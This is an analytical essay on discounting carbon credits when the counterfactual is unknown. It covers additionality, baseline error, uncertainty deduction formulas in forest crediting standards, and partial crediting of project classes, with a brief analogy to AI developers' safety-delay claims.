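# Discounting claimed effort when nobody can show what would have happened otherwise

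## Why claimed effort is hard to credit

A carbon credit is a tradable unit that stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies and governments buy credits to compensate for their own emissions. The projects that sell them include wind farms, protected forests and schemes that hand out fuel-saving cookstoves. Trexler, Broekhoff and Kosloff (2006), in *A Statistically-driven Approach to Offset-based GHG Additionality Determinations*, trace the first corporate carbon offset to 1989, when the power company AES funded an agroforestry project in Guatemala. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) report in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* that two mechanisms under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, have since issued credits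 for about 3.3 billion tonnes, and independent programmes for another 1.9 billion.

A buyer of carbon credits pays for the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the payment, pledge or policy in question. The counterfactual can only be estimated, not observed, and the estimates have often been poor. Probst and colleagues pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects, covering almost a billion tonnes of credits, and concluded that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission reductions. The share was 68% for projects that cut HFC-23, a potent industrial greenhouse gas, and 11% for cookstove projects. They found no statistically significant reduction for wind power.

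Some people would credit only a fraction of each claim, applying a discount or "haircut", while others would sort the claims better and reject the bad ones entirely.

### One kiln, 100 tonnes

Suppose a brickworks has an old coal-fired kiln that emits 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The owner replaces it with one that emits 200 tonnes for the same number of bricks, and asks a crediting programme for 100 credits. The owner measures the reduction against a baseline of 300 tonnes, an estimate of what the brickworks would have emitted otherwise.

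If the true difference is only 50 tonnes and the programme issues 100 credits, it has over-credited the project, because half the credits represent no reduction in emissions. This does more harm than a wasted subsidy would, because a buyer who uses all 100 credits instead of cutting 100 tonnes at home leaves 50 tonnes more in the atmosphere than if the buyer had made the cut.

The baseline is what would have happened without the credit revenue, and that may include the new kiln. *The Carbon Offset Guide* (Broekhoff, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2025) lists confusing a world without the revenue with a world without the project among the field's frequent misunderstandings. Suppose the owner would have bought the efficient kiln anyway to save on coal. The correct baseline is then 200 tonnes and the reduction to credit is zero, even though the kiln looks like climate effort when compared with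 no new kiln. This kiln would lack additionality, because an effort is additional only if it would not have happened without the incentive.

The Kyoto Protocol defines additional emission reductions by comparison with what would happen without the certified project. *What is Additionality?* (Gillenwater, 2012) points out that this amounts to asking whether the project caused itself. Gillenwater's remedy is to name the intervention, because people who discuss "what would have happened otherwise" have to say which intervention they assume is absent.

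### Three doubts, and what measurement can do about them

A reviewer reading the brickworks' file could doubt the quantity, the baseline or the additionality, and a discount might address any of these doubts.

Doubt about the quantity is doubt about whether the new kiln really emits 200 tonnes. The owner weighs the coal and multiplies by an assumed carbon content, but scales drift and coal varies, so the true figure might be anywhere between 190 and 210 tonnes. More samples and better scales narrow that range. Many programmes also subtract an uncertainty deduction, which can be based on the statistical error of the estimate.

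The baseline of 300 could be wrong. Without credits the owner might have patched up the old kiln and brought the figure down to 250, which would halve the saving. How serious this problem is depends on the type of project. For a landfill that captures and burns its methane, the baseline is more or less the methane that would have escaped. For a solar farm, as the Carbon Offset Guide notes, someone has to estimate which power stations ran less because of it. The errors can be large. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* puts the excess from generous baselines in that one programme at 30.0 million tonnes, with a 90% confidence interval from 20.5 to 38.6 million. Records of what other brickworks do with ageing kilns might expose such an error, but better instruments on the new kiln would not.

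The owner might also have bought the kiln anyway. Strictly, this is the extreme case of a baseline set too high, because the correct baseline would then equal the project's own emissions. Gillenwater nevertheless separates the additionality question (did the incentive cause the project?) from the crediting question (how far did the project improve on the baseline?). The separation is useful because a bad scale puts the credited reduction out by a few tonnes, while a wrong judgement on additionality makes the whole amount wrong.

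Suppose the owner now samples the coal daily for a year and shrinks the measurement error from ten tonnes to one. The chance that the kiln would have gone in regardless stays the same, because all the new data describe the world in which the credits existed. Trexler and colleagues argue that even reading the developer's mind would not settle the matter, since developers may not know what they would have done. Developers also have a financial interest in the answer, and Gillenwater observes that buyers do too, because both gain when a credit is approved and the public bears the loss if it is bad. Some credit brokers have begun to revise down the volumes in their portfolios. Cabiyo and Field (2025), in *Embracing imperfection*, judge that this works well for accounting errors but badly for additionality.

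Although nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, other kinds of evidence can help. Burning off the methane from an abandoned coal mine earns its owner nothing apart from credits, so where no law requires it, the credits are almost certainly the reason. The Center for Global Development's *Ranking Carbon Offsets* likewise puts gas capture at the top for confidence. For less obvious cases, Michaelowa (2026), in *How to ensure environmental integrity of Article 6.2*, reads the research as showing that a developer's account of the "barriers" a project faced is no test at all. He would combine checks on legal requirements and common practice with an investment test whose figures an independent party examines closely. Researchers can also compare participants with similar firms that never had access to credits. This might show that four in ten new kilns would have been installed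 anyway, but not whether a particular owner's kiln is among them.

### Two ways of being wrong

Programmes mostly handle additionality with a pass-fail test that accepts or rejects a claim in full. Such a test can wrongly accept a project that would have happened anyway, or wrongly reject one that needed the money. Trexler and colleagues call the results "phantom reductions" and "lost opportunities", and they draw on statistics to point out that reducing one generally increases the other.

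The paper also shows how misleading a test's accuracy can be. Reductions often happen for reasons unrelated to climate, so the pool of non-additional projects is very large. With five billion tonnes of such reductions on offer, a test that wrongly passes just 10% of them lets in 500 million tonnes. The paper puts demand at the time at around 700 million tonnes, so non-additional reductions could still supply most of the market even if the test rejected 90% of them.

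False acceptances and false rejections hurt different people. The Carbon Offset Guide stresses that only false acceptances raise emissions, which is a reason for a strict test. But a strict test also makes credits scarcer and more expensive, and it tends to reject the wrong projects. The cheapest reductions come from projects that need only a small payment to go ahead, and Gillenwater notes that reviewers are more likely to reject these projects by mistake. From outside, they look much like projects that would have gone ahead without the payment. Trexler and colleagues seem right to conclude that the balance between the errors is a policy choice with no technical solution.

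The pass mark is also awkward. The Carbon Offset Guide gives the example of a quality score out of 100 with a pass mark of 50, and questions whether a buyer should feel comfortable with a 51. A project scoring 49 would get nothing.

Crediting a fraction of each claim avoids the all-or-nothing choice between accepting and rejecting it. Imagine 100 brickworks that each claim 100 tonnes of reductions. Sixty of them needed the credits, forty did not, and no reviewer can tell which is which. If the programme accepts every claim, it issues 10,000 credits for 6,000 tonnes of real reductions. If it rejects them all, it issues nothing, and the sixty lose their funding. If it gives each brickworks 60 credits (a crediting rate of 0.6), it issues 6,000 credits, which is the right total provided the sixty still go ahead on the smaller payment. But every award is wrong, because the sixty each receive 40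 credits too few and the other forty each receive 60 credits for reductions they would have made anyway.

The arithmetic works only if some of the projects are real. An earlier edition of the guide, by Carbon Offset Research and Education (2019), discusses buyers who discount for themselves by retiring 200 credits against 100 tonnes of emissions. It accepts this as a hedge but not as a substitute for checking quality, because doubling the number of non-additional credits still does nothing for the climate.

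### Right on average, or safe in each case

People use the word "discount" for rules with different purposes. *Discounting offsets* (Kollmuss, Lazarus and Smith, 2010) mentions discounts that favor certain project types or regions for reasons other than doubt. Of the discounts that do respond to doubt, some aim to get the total right on average across many claims, and others aim to make overstatement unlikely in each individual claim. These two aims can lead to very different numbers, even though they sound similar.

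Now suppose that ten brickworks again claim 100 tonnes each, but five really cut 100 tonnes, three cut 60 and two cut 10. The true total is 700 tonnes. The reviewer knows this spread but not how much each one cut.

| Aim | Credits per kiln | Discount | Total credited | Kilns over-credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total | 70 | 30% | 700 | 5 of 10 |
| At most 2 kilns in 10 overstated | 60 | 40% | 600 | 2 of 10 |
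| At most 1 kiln in 10 overstated | 10 | 90% | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The 30% discount gets the total exactly right but over-credits half the kilns. That may be fine for a government that cares about the national total, but a company that buys from one kiln and advertises the result has reason to want the cautious figure. That figure depends on how much risk of overstatement somebody decides to tolerate, and in this example a small change in tolerance cuts the award from 60 credits to 10 on the same evidence. Cabiyo and Field draw a similar contrast between crediting the central estimate and crediting the lower bound of the uncertainty. They suggest starting low and releasing more credits as the uncertainty shrinks. They also report that over-crediting is common and under-crediting rare, so errors in the claims as they stand do not cancel out, and even getting the total right requires some discount.

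When the cautious aim is applied to additionality alone, it becomes a pass-fail test again and never yields partial credit. Suppose no award may have more than a 5% chance of overstating the reduction. In the earlier example, sixty of the 100 brickworks are additional, so any award above zero overstates the reduction at the other forty, and only an award of zero meets the requirement. If 96 were additional, the full 100 credits would meet it. Anyone who defends partial credit for a project that is probably but not certainly additional therefore has to defend it as an average over many projects.

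Two other deductions are easy to mistake for these. The first insures against the later loss of carbon that a project did store. California's forest projects, for example, contribute a share of their credits to a common reserve against fire, drought and bankruptcy. The second is a discount for time, which treats temporary storage as worth some fraction of permanent storage. Brander and Broekhoff (2023) reject this conversion in *The problem with discounting and some alternative solutions* because the resulting "tonne" has a completely different effect on cumulative emissions.

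### The same comparison in a claim about AI

A statement such as "we delayed this AI model for safety" also compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a developer announces that it held a model back for three months. Outsiders can see the release date but not the baseline, which is the date the company would have released the model if safety had not been a concern. Choosing an ambitious internal schedule as the baseline after the fact lengthens the delay, just as an inflated figure for the old kiln adds tonnes. The cause is also uncertain. A chip shortage, a bug or a rival's launch might have produced the same three-month delay, in which case the developer deserves no credit for restraint. More test reports and a fuller timeline would document the delay better without showing what caused it. The developer knows more than any reviewer, but it gains from overstating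 its restraint, and its own managers may not know what they would have done.

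## Deductions scaled to measured uncertainty

Of the three doubts about the brickworks, the doubt about quantity is the easiest to express as a number. The owner can report a statistical error with the estimate, and the programme can subtract more when the error is larger. Cabiyo and Field report that most crediting standards include some uncertainty deduction, often a flat one of 10% or less. More careful rules scale the deduction to the error, and several come from forest crediting, where measurement is hard.

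The argument for scaling deductions to uncertainty is that it gives those who measure emission reductions a reason to measure them better. A forest agency decides how many sample plots its crews visit and how closely its analysts check satellite images. If a programme paid on the central estimate regardless of its uncertainty, extra plots would cost the agency money and earn it nothing, while buyers and the atmosphere would bear the risk of a bad figure. A deduction shifts some of that risk to the agency, which can reduce it. Neeff (2021), in *What is the risk of overestimating emission reductions from forests*, expects such discounts to encourage better data collection and make funders more willing to pay.

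A published formula also sets in advance the deduction for a given error. The claimant can work it out before spending anything on measurement, and a critic can check it afterwards. Reviewers and claimants can still argue about how large the error is, but more data can help to settle that technical argument. Without a formula, they would also have to negotiate the deduction, and a claimant with political weight might do better than one with good data.

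### From an interval to a deduction

Suppose a claimant estimates a reduction of 100 tonnes, with a 90% confidence interval of 60 to 140 tonnes. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true figure about nine times in ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, the misses are split evenly between the two sides, so the true figure has roughly a 5% chance of being below 60 tonnes.

The first step is to convert the half-width of 40 tonnes to a standard error, the usual unit of statistical spread. On a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, so one standard error is 40 ÷ 1.645, or 24.3 tonnes.

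Someone then has to decide how often an award may exceed the true reduction. Each level of risk corresponds to a number of standard errors: 1.645 for a 5% risk, 0.524 for 30%, 0.431 for one in three, and zero for 50%, which means crediting the central estimate. The deduction is the standard error multiplied by that number:

deduction = (half-width ÷ 1.645) × multiplier for the tolerated risk

With a 30% risk of overstatement, the deduction is 12.8 tonnes and the claimant receives 87.2 credits. With a 5% risk, the deduction is the full 40 tonnes, leaving 60 credits. Neeff explains that crediting the lower end of a 90% interval gives 95% confidence against overstatement, because the credited amount is too high only if the true value falls below the interval.

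The interval combines smaller errors. In a forest programme, emissions are the area of forest lost multiplied by the carbon released per hectare. If the area is uncertain by 2% and the carbon by 5%, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 2² + 5², or about 5.4%. This is less than their sum because independent errors tend to partly cancel.

The percentage error grows sharply at the next step, when the agency subtracts this year's emissions from the baseline. Neeff works through a programme that cuts emissions by 30%, with the baseline and the new level each uncertain by 20%. If the baseline is 100 tonnes, emissions fall to 70, with errors of 20 and 14 tonnes. Both figures rely on the same carbon-per-hectare number, so they share some of the error, and Neeff assumes a correlation of 0.4. The reduction is then 30 tonnes plus or minus 19, an uncertainty of 64%. A programme can therefore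 estimate its emissions fairly well and still have only a rough estimate of its reduction, especially if the reduction is small.

### Three rules applied to the same estimate

The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) credits whole countries or regions for protecting forests. REDD+ is the United Nations' name for efforts to reduce emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. ART's standard is called TREES, and Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0* counts programmes in 27 jurisdictions that hold a quarter of the world's tropical forest. According to *REDD+ Uncertainty Training*, an online course, version 2.0 of the standard requires participants to run a simulation at least 10,000 times and take the 90% interval from the results. *Monte Carlo Simulation Tools for REDD+ Uncertainty Estimates* gives the equations that turn the half-width of that interval into a deduction. They use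 the multiplier for a 30% risk, so the deduction is about 32% of the half-width, and the example claim loses 12.8 tonnes.

ART released TREES 3.0 in June 2026 to replace version 2.0, from 2021. The draft circulated for comment seems to have kept a discount similar to the old one. *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard* (Schneider, Lauer and colleagues, 2025) objects that the draft's "allowable" risk factor appears to reduce the accounting for uncertainty by more than two thirds, compared with 68% under the 2.0 formula.

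The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF), which pays countries for reducing forest emissions, uses a table of steps instead. The deduction is 8% for uncertainty between 30% and 60%, 12% between 60% and 100%, and 15% above 100%. The example claim falls in the 8% band and keeps 92 credits. The table may matter less in future, since the *FCPF 2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes plans to help FCPF programmes move to TREES 3.0.

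Verra runs the Verified Carbon Standard. Its *VCS Methodology Requirements* allow a crediting method to ignore random error if the half-width of the 90% confidence interval is at most 10% of the estimated reduction. Above that, the method must apply a deduction using the multiplier for a one-in-three risk, which takes 10.5 tonnes off the example claim. Verra credits this rule to Neeff's paper. Neeff did the research while consulting for several organisations, including Verra and the World Bank. If the half-width exceeds 100% of the estimate, the reduction earns no credits.

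Verra revised these requirements in December 2025 but did not change the multiplier. Verra's *VCS Version 5* (2025) describes the changes on uncertainty as clarifications. Uncertainty matters only where it could lead to overestimation. For removals that build up slowly, such as carbon in soil or growing trees, uncertainty may exceed the 100% limit in early years if it stays below that limit over ten years. The new text applies immediately to methods under development, but the previous version remains active until July 2027, according to Verra's *Rules and Requirements* page.

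The table below applies the three rules to the example. For comparison, it also includes the strict option of crediting only the lower end of the interval. The last column follows from the bell curve and is not part of the Facility's rule.

| Rule | Deduction | Credits | Chance that the award overstates the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Carbon Partnership Facility | 8% | 92.0 | 37% |
| Verra | 10.5% | 89.5 | 33% |
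| ART TREES 2.0 | 12.8% | 87.2 | 30% |
| Lower end of the 90% interval | 40% | 60.0 | 5% |

The three programmes end up within five credits of each other, and all are lenient, accepting roughly a one-in-three chance that a claimant with this estimate receives too many credits. Someone told that a credit carries a "conservative" deduction might reasonably expect something nearer the bottom row. Verra seems to have been nearer to it once, since Neeff describes the 2019 version of its standard as using the 90% interval, which accepts a 5% risk.

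The rules diverge more when measurement is very poor. A claim of 100 tonnes plus or minus 110 earns nothing from Verra, about 65 credits from the TREES formula taken alone, and 85 from the Facility's table. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the Facility's table credits too much is about 41% at an uncertainty of 60%, and it approaches 50% as uncertainty grows. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that a claimant who measures badly should bear the consequences.

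*REDD+ Uncertainty Training* defends the cap by arguing that it lets a country with very high uncertainty report it in full without extra penalty, and still gives the country a reason to improve. The first point seems right, because a steep penalty would tempt claimants to leave out sources of error. But the country has a reason to improve only if it can get its uncertainty below 100%, since going from 300% to 110% takes a lot of work and doesn't change the award.

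A continuous formula avoids this problem. If a country claims a million tonnes and halves its uncertainty from 40% to 20%, it gains about 64,000 credits under the TREES formula. At an assumed price of $10 each, those credits would be worth $640,000, enough to pay for many sample plots. Under the Facility's table, cutting the uncertainty from 40% to 31% earns no extra credits.

Rules can also differ in which error they use. *Improving uncertainty in forest carbon accounting for REDD+ mitigation efforts* (Yanai, Wayson and colleagues, 2020) compared deductions under an earlier version of TREES, the Facility and the Green Climate Fund, a United Nations fund for developing countries. The earlier TREES based its deductions on the errors in the baseline and in current emissions separately, while the other two used the error in the difference between them. Neeff calculates that separate deductions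 can be about 1.4 times as large at the same level of risk. The same published percentage could therefore have different meanings in two programmes.

### How large the errors are

Neeff collected the errors that 18 countries reported in proposals to the Facility's Carbon Fund. The countries followed a common standard and went through outside review, which makes their figures unusually comparable. Each figure is the half-width of a 90% interval.

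Most estimates of average carbon per hectare were uncertain by 5 to 15%. Most estimates of the area of forest lost were uncertain by less than 20%, compared with 10 to 40% for the area of forest gained, because clearings are easier to see in satellite images than trees slowly returning to pasture. More than half of the countries reported an uncertainty of 10 to 30% for their total historical emissions. Most estimates of emissions from degradation, where a forest thins out but remains a forest, were uncertain by 40 to 60%, and some estimates of the carbon taken up by recovering forest were uncertain by more than 80%.

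These are errors in emissions. The countries had not yet reported reductions, so Neeff projected the errors in reductions from scenarios like the one that gave 64%. The paper proposes discounts of between 9% and 44% on that basis. Its full table ranges from 1.5% for a precise estimate with a 40% tolerated risk to 70% for a poor estimate with a 5% risk. For any given estimate, the discount depends heavily on the tolerated risk. A reduction uncertain by 60% loses 60% of its credits at a 5% risk and 19% at a 30% risk.

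Neeff regards the 18 countries as close to a best case, because they had technical help and the prospect of payment. Even so, only some included classification errors in their area estimates. Some chose not to report the error for changes within forests and accepted the maximum deduction instead. In reports to the United Nations climate convention, which get no comparable audit, many countries said little or nothing about uncertainty, and some made obvious mistakes.

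A claimant can shrink its deduction as much by reporting a narrower uncertainty interval as by measuring better, and leaving out a source of error costs less than sending crews into a forest to take more measurements. This weakens the claim that a formula leaves little to bargain over. A formula still seems preferable to open negotiation, but it needs a reviewer with the authority to reject a claimant's estimate of its own error.

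### Errors that cancel

Random errors partly cancel when somebody adds claims together, since some estimates are too high and others too low. Neeff illustrates this with four projects:

| Project | Estimated reduction (tonnes) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | ±50% |
| 2 | 150 | ±25% |
| 3 | 100 | ±15% |
| 4 | 200 | ±10% |
| Total | 500 | ±10% |

The estimate of the total is as precise as the most precise project estimate in it. A programme that applies the TREES formula to each project separately deducts about 31 tonnes, compared with about 16 if it applies the formula to the total with the same 30% risk. Deducting project by project therefore probably denies credit for about 15 tonnes of real reductions.

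The gap between deducting from each claim and deducting from the total widens as the number of claims grows. If the claims are similar and independent, the total's relative error shrinks with the square root of their number, so 100 claims of 100 tonnes, each uncertain by 40%, add up to 10,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 4%. Separate deductions would remove 1,275 tonnes, ten times what the same formula would remove from the total.

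Neeff makes a similar point about risk. If each programme has a one-in-three chance of receiving too many credits, a group of ten similar programmes has only about a 7% chance of receiving too many overall, and a group of twenty about 4%. Discounts that look lenient for one claim can therefore be quite strict for a large portfolio. An average discount of 20% also means 20% less funding, which Neeff warns could make some forest programmes unworkable.

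As with the ten kilns, whether to discount each claim or the total depends on who relies on the figure. Most standards apply the deduction before the buyer is known, so they discount every claim as though the buyer will rely on it alone.

Adding claims together cancels out their errors only if those errors are independent of each other, and claims that share a calculation factor also share its error. If a hundred programmes all use a figure for carbon per hectare that is 10% too high, adding their claims together does not correct it.

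### Getting deducted credits back

Measurements often improve after a first claim. A country may, for example, commission a better forest inventory five years later and learn that its original estimate was about right. Under most crediting methods, as Cabiyo and Field complain, it cannot recover the credits it lost at the start. The deduction therefore encourages better measurement less than it could, because new data can raise only future awards.

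Their remedy of starting low and releasing credits later adapts the shared reserves to which forest projects already contribute credits in case of fire. A programme would issue credits up to the lower end of the uncertainty range and put the rest into a similar reserve. If later evidence showed that it had issued too many, it would cancel reserve credits to cover the excess.

With the example claim, the programme would issue 60 credits and hold 40 in reserve. If better data later put the reduction at 95 tonnes plus or minus 10, the lower end would rise to 85 and the claimant would receive another 25 credits. If the better data put it at 50 tonnes plus or minus 10, the lower end would fall to 40 and the programme would cancel 20 credits from the reserve to cover the excess it already issued.

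This makes a strict initial deduction easier to defend, because it delays credits rather than cancelling them. It also makes a claimant's income harder to predict, as Cabiyo and Field acknowledge, and a project that needs money at the start may not survive on 60 credits and the promise of more later. To identify past over-crediting, they suggest treating a credit as invalid if the newest version of the crediting method would not have produced it. But the organisations that write those methods usually earn a fee on each credit, so they have a financial reason to delay updates that would invalidate many of them.

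TREES is a partial exception to the complaint. According to *REDD+ Uncertainty Training*, version 2.0 lets a participant recover excess deductions when its cumulative uncertainty falls over a crediting period of several years. This can happen even if no single year's measurement improves, because errors cancel across years much as they do across countries. If the programme treated five annual claims of 100 tonnes separately, each uncertain by 40%, it would deduct about 64 tonnes in total. If the annual errors were fully independent, the deduction on the five-year total would be about 28 tonnes, and the participant could recover the remaining 35 or so. Participants with real forest estimates would recover less, because they usually use the same carbon-per-hectare figure every year.

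### A precise measurement against a wrong baseline

All of these deductions respond to random error, which more sampling reduces. A precise estimate can still be wrong because of systematic error. Verra's rules require crediting methods to keep systematic error as low as is practical, but the formula does not include it. Neeff names this omission as one of the two main limits of discounting, along with the understated total.

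Suppose forest loss in a province caused 200 tonnes of emissions a year over the past five years and causes 100 tonnes this year. Cattle prices have fallen, so farmers have less reason to clear land, and emissions would have dropped to 120 tonnes without any programme. The true reduction is therefore 20 tonnes. The province has excellent satellite data and reports a reduction of 100 tonnes, plus or minus 10, compared with the past five years. The TREES formula deducts 3 tonnes and Verra's rules deduct nothing, so the province receives 97 or 100 credits. A neighbouring province with a correct baseline but poorer data, uncertain by 40%, receives fewer.

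Schneider and colleagues at the German research institute Oeko-Institut criticize the draft TREES 3.0 for leaving what they consider the largest source of uncertainty in the whole approach out of its deduction. The draft set the baseline at a jurisdiction's average emissions over the previous five years, but their preliminary analysis of historical deforestation found that one five-year average is often a poor guide to the next five years. The deduction also left out error in the equations that convert tree measurements into carbon, on the ground that the same error affects both periods. Schneider and colleagues reply that if those equations overstate carbon by 10% in both periods, they also overstate the reduction by 10%.

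Baseline errors do not cancel across countries either, even when they are as often too low as too high. If two provinces do nothing to protect their forests, and emissions happen to fall by 50 tonnes in one and rise by 50 in the other, the average change is zero. But the first province can claim 50 credits and the second claims none, because a programme does not issue negative credits, so together they receive 50 credits for no effort. Schneider and colleagues likewise expect jurisdictions whose baselines are too high to supply a disproportionate share of all credits. Neeff's argument for smaller deductions on a pooled total therefore does not extend to baselines.

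The formula could account for part of the baseline problem. Schneider and colleagues would measure how much deforestation has varied from one five-year period to the next and lower the baseline accordingly, at a 95% confidence level. If past averages in the example predicted the following period only to within 70 tonnes, the baseline would drop from 200 to 130 and the award from 100 credits to 30, much closer to the true 20. But the formula would also take 70 credits from a province with the same past variation that had really cut its emissions by 100 tonnes, because past variation doesn't show why emissions fell this time. Schneider and colleagues would therefore also require evidence that a jurisdiction had carried out its planned measures, and would give no credits where it had not.

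## Crediting a fraction to reflect probable non-additionality

Measuring the new kiln more accurately won't show whether the owner would have bought it without credits. But a programme could estimate what share of kilns of that type owners would have bought anyway, instead of judging each kiln separately. If the share is about half, it would issue every owner half the credits.

People have also proposed discounts for other purposes. Kollmuss and colleagues mention strengthening the environmental integrity of credits and correcting perverse incentives. *Partial Additionality* (Newlin and Moffa, 2025) cites proposals to discount so that trading produces a net cut in emissions instead of just moving them, and to vary the discount with the cost of each technology.

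The crediting rate depends on the programme's aim. If half of a class of projects is additional, a rate of 0.5 only makes the total credited match the total real reductions. If the programme also aims to leave a tenth of the real reductions uncredited, to benefit the atmosphere, the rate has to fall to 0.45. When one rate serves several aims, it is hard to say what evidence would show it to be wrong. Kollmuss and colleagues add that every kind of discount needs a rate that is politically acceptable as well as effective, and they call discounting "no silver bullet".

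*Options for utilizing the CDM for global emission reductions* (2010), a study for the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), examines discounts in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for crediting projects in developing countries. It describes them as technically feasible but a massive political challenge. In its economic model, discounts and stricter baselines increased emission reductions only modestly.

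### A ratio in an American climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped greenhouse gas emissions in the United States and let companies use offset credits in place of some emission allowances. The draft required 1.25 offset credits to replace one allowance, a crediting rate of 0.8. The Center for Progressive Reform thought this might be somewhat desirable given the uncertainties about offsets. A rate of 0.8 gives the correct total if four in every five credited tonnes are real reductions.

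The bill that Representatives Waxman and Markey introduced in May 2009 dropped the ratio for domestic offsets, and for international offsets from 2012 to 2017. The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate Bill Analysis, Part 3* reports the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that the change would increase the use of domestic offsets by 11% and lower the price of allowances by 7% every year. Such ratios are hard to defend in a legislature partly because companies would notice cheaper allowances at once, but nobody could point to the particular credits that were not real. The bill passed the House but not the Senate. According to Columbia Law School, a Senate proposal from 2010 also let companies exchange international credits one for one before 2018.

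Buyers who retire extra credits (permanently take them off the market) choose their own ratio. The Offset Guide suggests spreading the extra purchases over a range of projects, and adds that the higher cost may push a buyer to cut more of its own emissions. The guide notes that "discounting" strictly means issuing fewer credits than the reductions a project achieved. That leaves the project with fewer credits to sell. If a buyer instead retires two credits for each tonne it emits, the brickworks still sells all 100 of its credits, and the buyer pays for the extra ones. Ratings firms such as Sylvera offer data that buyers can use to set a different adjustment for each project.

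### The case for judging a whole class

Reviewers often test a wind farm's additionality by comparing its expected annual return with a hurdle rate, the lowest return investors would accept. Suppose the hurdle is 8%. A farm that would earn 7% without credits and 9% with them is additional. One that would earn 8.5% without credits would go ahead anyway, and one that would earn only 7.5% with credits would not attract investors.

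This test gives developers a reason to understate their returns. A farm with a return of 7.9% gets all its credits and a farm with 8.1% gets none, so a developer who expects 8.5% can gain a lot by reporting 7.5%. Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues (2025), in *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets*, point out that the same developer must also persuade investors that the project is profitable. They propose crediting each class of projects according to the share that is additional. Each combination of country and project type would have its own crediting rate, and every project on an approved list would receive credits at that rate without an individual test. Regulators would update the lists and rates when circumstances change, for example when a government introduces a new subsidy.

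A developer could not then gain by understating its project's return. Regulators would also face a question that comparisons with similar firms can help answer. The atmosphere responds to total emissions, and Munnings, Leard and Bento observe that a programme's net effect on emissions depends on how over-crediting and under-crediting balance out across its projects.

Honest developers might prefer such a system as well. A wind farm that needs only half its credits to reach the hurdle rate can borrow against a guaranteed half. Under a pass-fail test, it has to pay for an application first and may get nothing. If a reviewer thinks a project has an even chance of being additional, awarding half the credits reflects that belief better than awarding all or none.

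### Ten thousand simulated wind farms

Ruan and colleagues tested their proposal in a simulation based on 1,614 Chinese wind projects that had applied to the CDM, almost all of which used a hurdle rate of 8%. On average, developers reported a return of 6.2% without credits and expected credits to add 2.8 percentage points. The researchers used these data to generate 10,000 artificial wind farms of 50 megawatts each. Since they had created the farms, they knew each one's true return and could score every decision.

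The CDM had accepted 94% of the real applications, which Ruan and colleagues took as a sign of leniency. They assumed, based on research into Indian wind farms, that only half of the artificial farms were additional. For half to be additional, the average true return must be 8%, so they also assumed that every developer understates its return by 1.8 percentage points.

They then compared two systems. Under pass-fail testing, a regulator observes each farm's true return with some error and is less likely to accept farms with higher returns. In the main scenario, this regulator believes that 90% of the farms are additional and in effect applies a hurdle of 8.73%. Under partial crediting, every farm that applies receives half its credits.

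Pass-fail testing gave full credits to 79.4% of the farms, and partial crediting gave half credits to 94.4%. Partial crediting produced 9,959 more tonnes of real reductions per farm each year, while the value of the credits traded fell by $485,800 per farm. Reductions per million dollars of credits rose from 16,395 to 53,290 tonnes.

In their supplement, Ruan and colleagues repeat the comparison with three other regulators. The last column below gives their results, and the two columns before it follow from their figures for trade and for reductions per dollar.

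| Regulator under pass-fail testing | Reductions with pass-fail testing (tonnes per farm per year) | Reductions with half credits | Change from switching to half credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% at random | 2,700 | 25,900 | +23,171 |
| Lenient and imprecise (main scenario) | 15,900 | 25,900 | +9,959 |
| Unbiased but imprecise | 23,500 | 25,900 | +2,379 |
| Unbiased and nearly perfect | 46,400 | 25,900 | −20,470 |

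Most of the advantage of partial crediting therefore comes from replacing a lenient regulator. The gain over an unbiased regulator with mediocre judgement is small, and a nearly perfect regulator using a pass-fail test cuts far more emissions than partial crediting does. The main paper states that pass-fail testing does better only if the regulator is unbiased and accurate and the crediting rate is also far from the true share, below 0.2 or above 0.6. The supplement contradicts this, because its nearly perfect regulator does better even though the crediting rate equals the true share.

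How much that defeat matters depends on what counts as a reduction. The results fit a measure that adds up the tonnes cut by additional farms and subtracts the credits issued to non-additional ones. Suppose 100 projects each claim 100 tonnes, and half of them are additional. On this measure a perfect test scores 5,000 tonnes, half credits score 2,500 and accepting everyone scores zero, which is close to the pattern in the table. But buyers also emit a tonne for every genuine credit they use. If those emissions count too, the perfect test and half credits score the same, because each issues 5,000 credits for 5,000 real tonnes (as long as the additional projects still go ahead on half the credits). The perfect test still has one advantage, which is that all the money goes to projects that need it.

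The trade figures look less reliable than the figures for reductions. In all four scenarios they imply that trade under partial crediting is half of trade under pass-fail testing. But trade under partial crediting should not rise and fall with trade under pass-fail testing, because no regulator is judging individual farms. Giving half credits to 94.4% of the farms amounts to 47.2% of all possible credits, compared with 79.4% under pass-fail testing in the main scenario, so trade should fall by about 41%. A nearly perfect regulator would accept roughly half the farms, so switching to partial crediting would hardly reduce trade. In the supplement, reductions per million dollars still rise in that case, from 73,992 to 82,638 tonnes. With consistent trade figures they would probably fall.

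### The true share and the rate

Finding the right rate is the hardest part of the proposal, and the simulation doesn't test it. The regulator's rate is 0.5, and the researchers also set the true share of additional projects at 0.5. If only 30% of the projects were additional, a rate of 0.5 would create 50 credits for every 30 real tonnes. Adding more projects to the class would not reduce the error.

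Ruan and colleagues varied both the crediting rate and the additional share. Partial crediting generally cut emissions most when the two were close, and the best rate was slightly below the true share, at about 0.4 for a share of 0.5. A regulator who is unsure of the share therefore has some reason to err toward a lower rate. When the researchers added over-crediting from other causes, such as bad baselines, real reductions fell to zero at about 35% false credits under pass-fail testing, but only above 50% under partial crediting.

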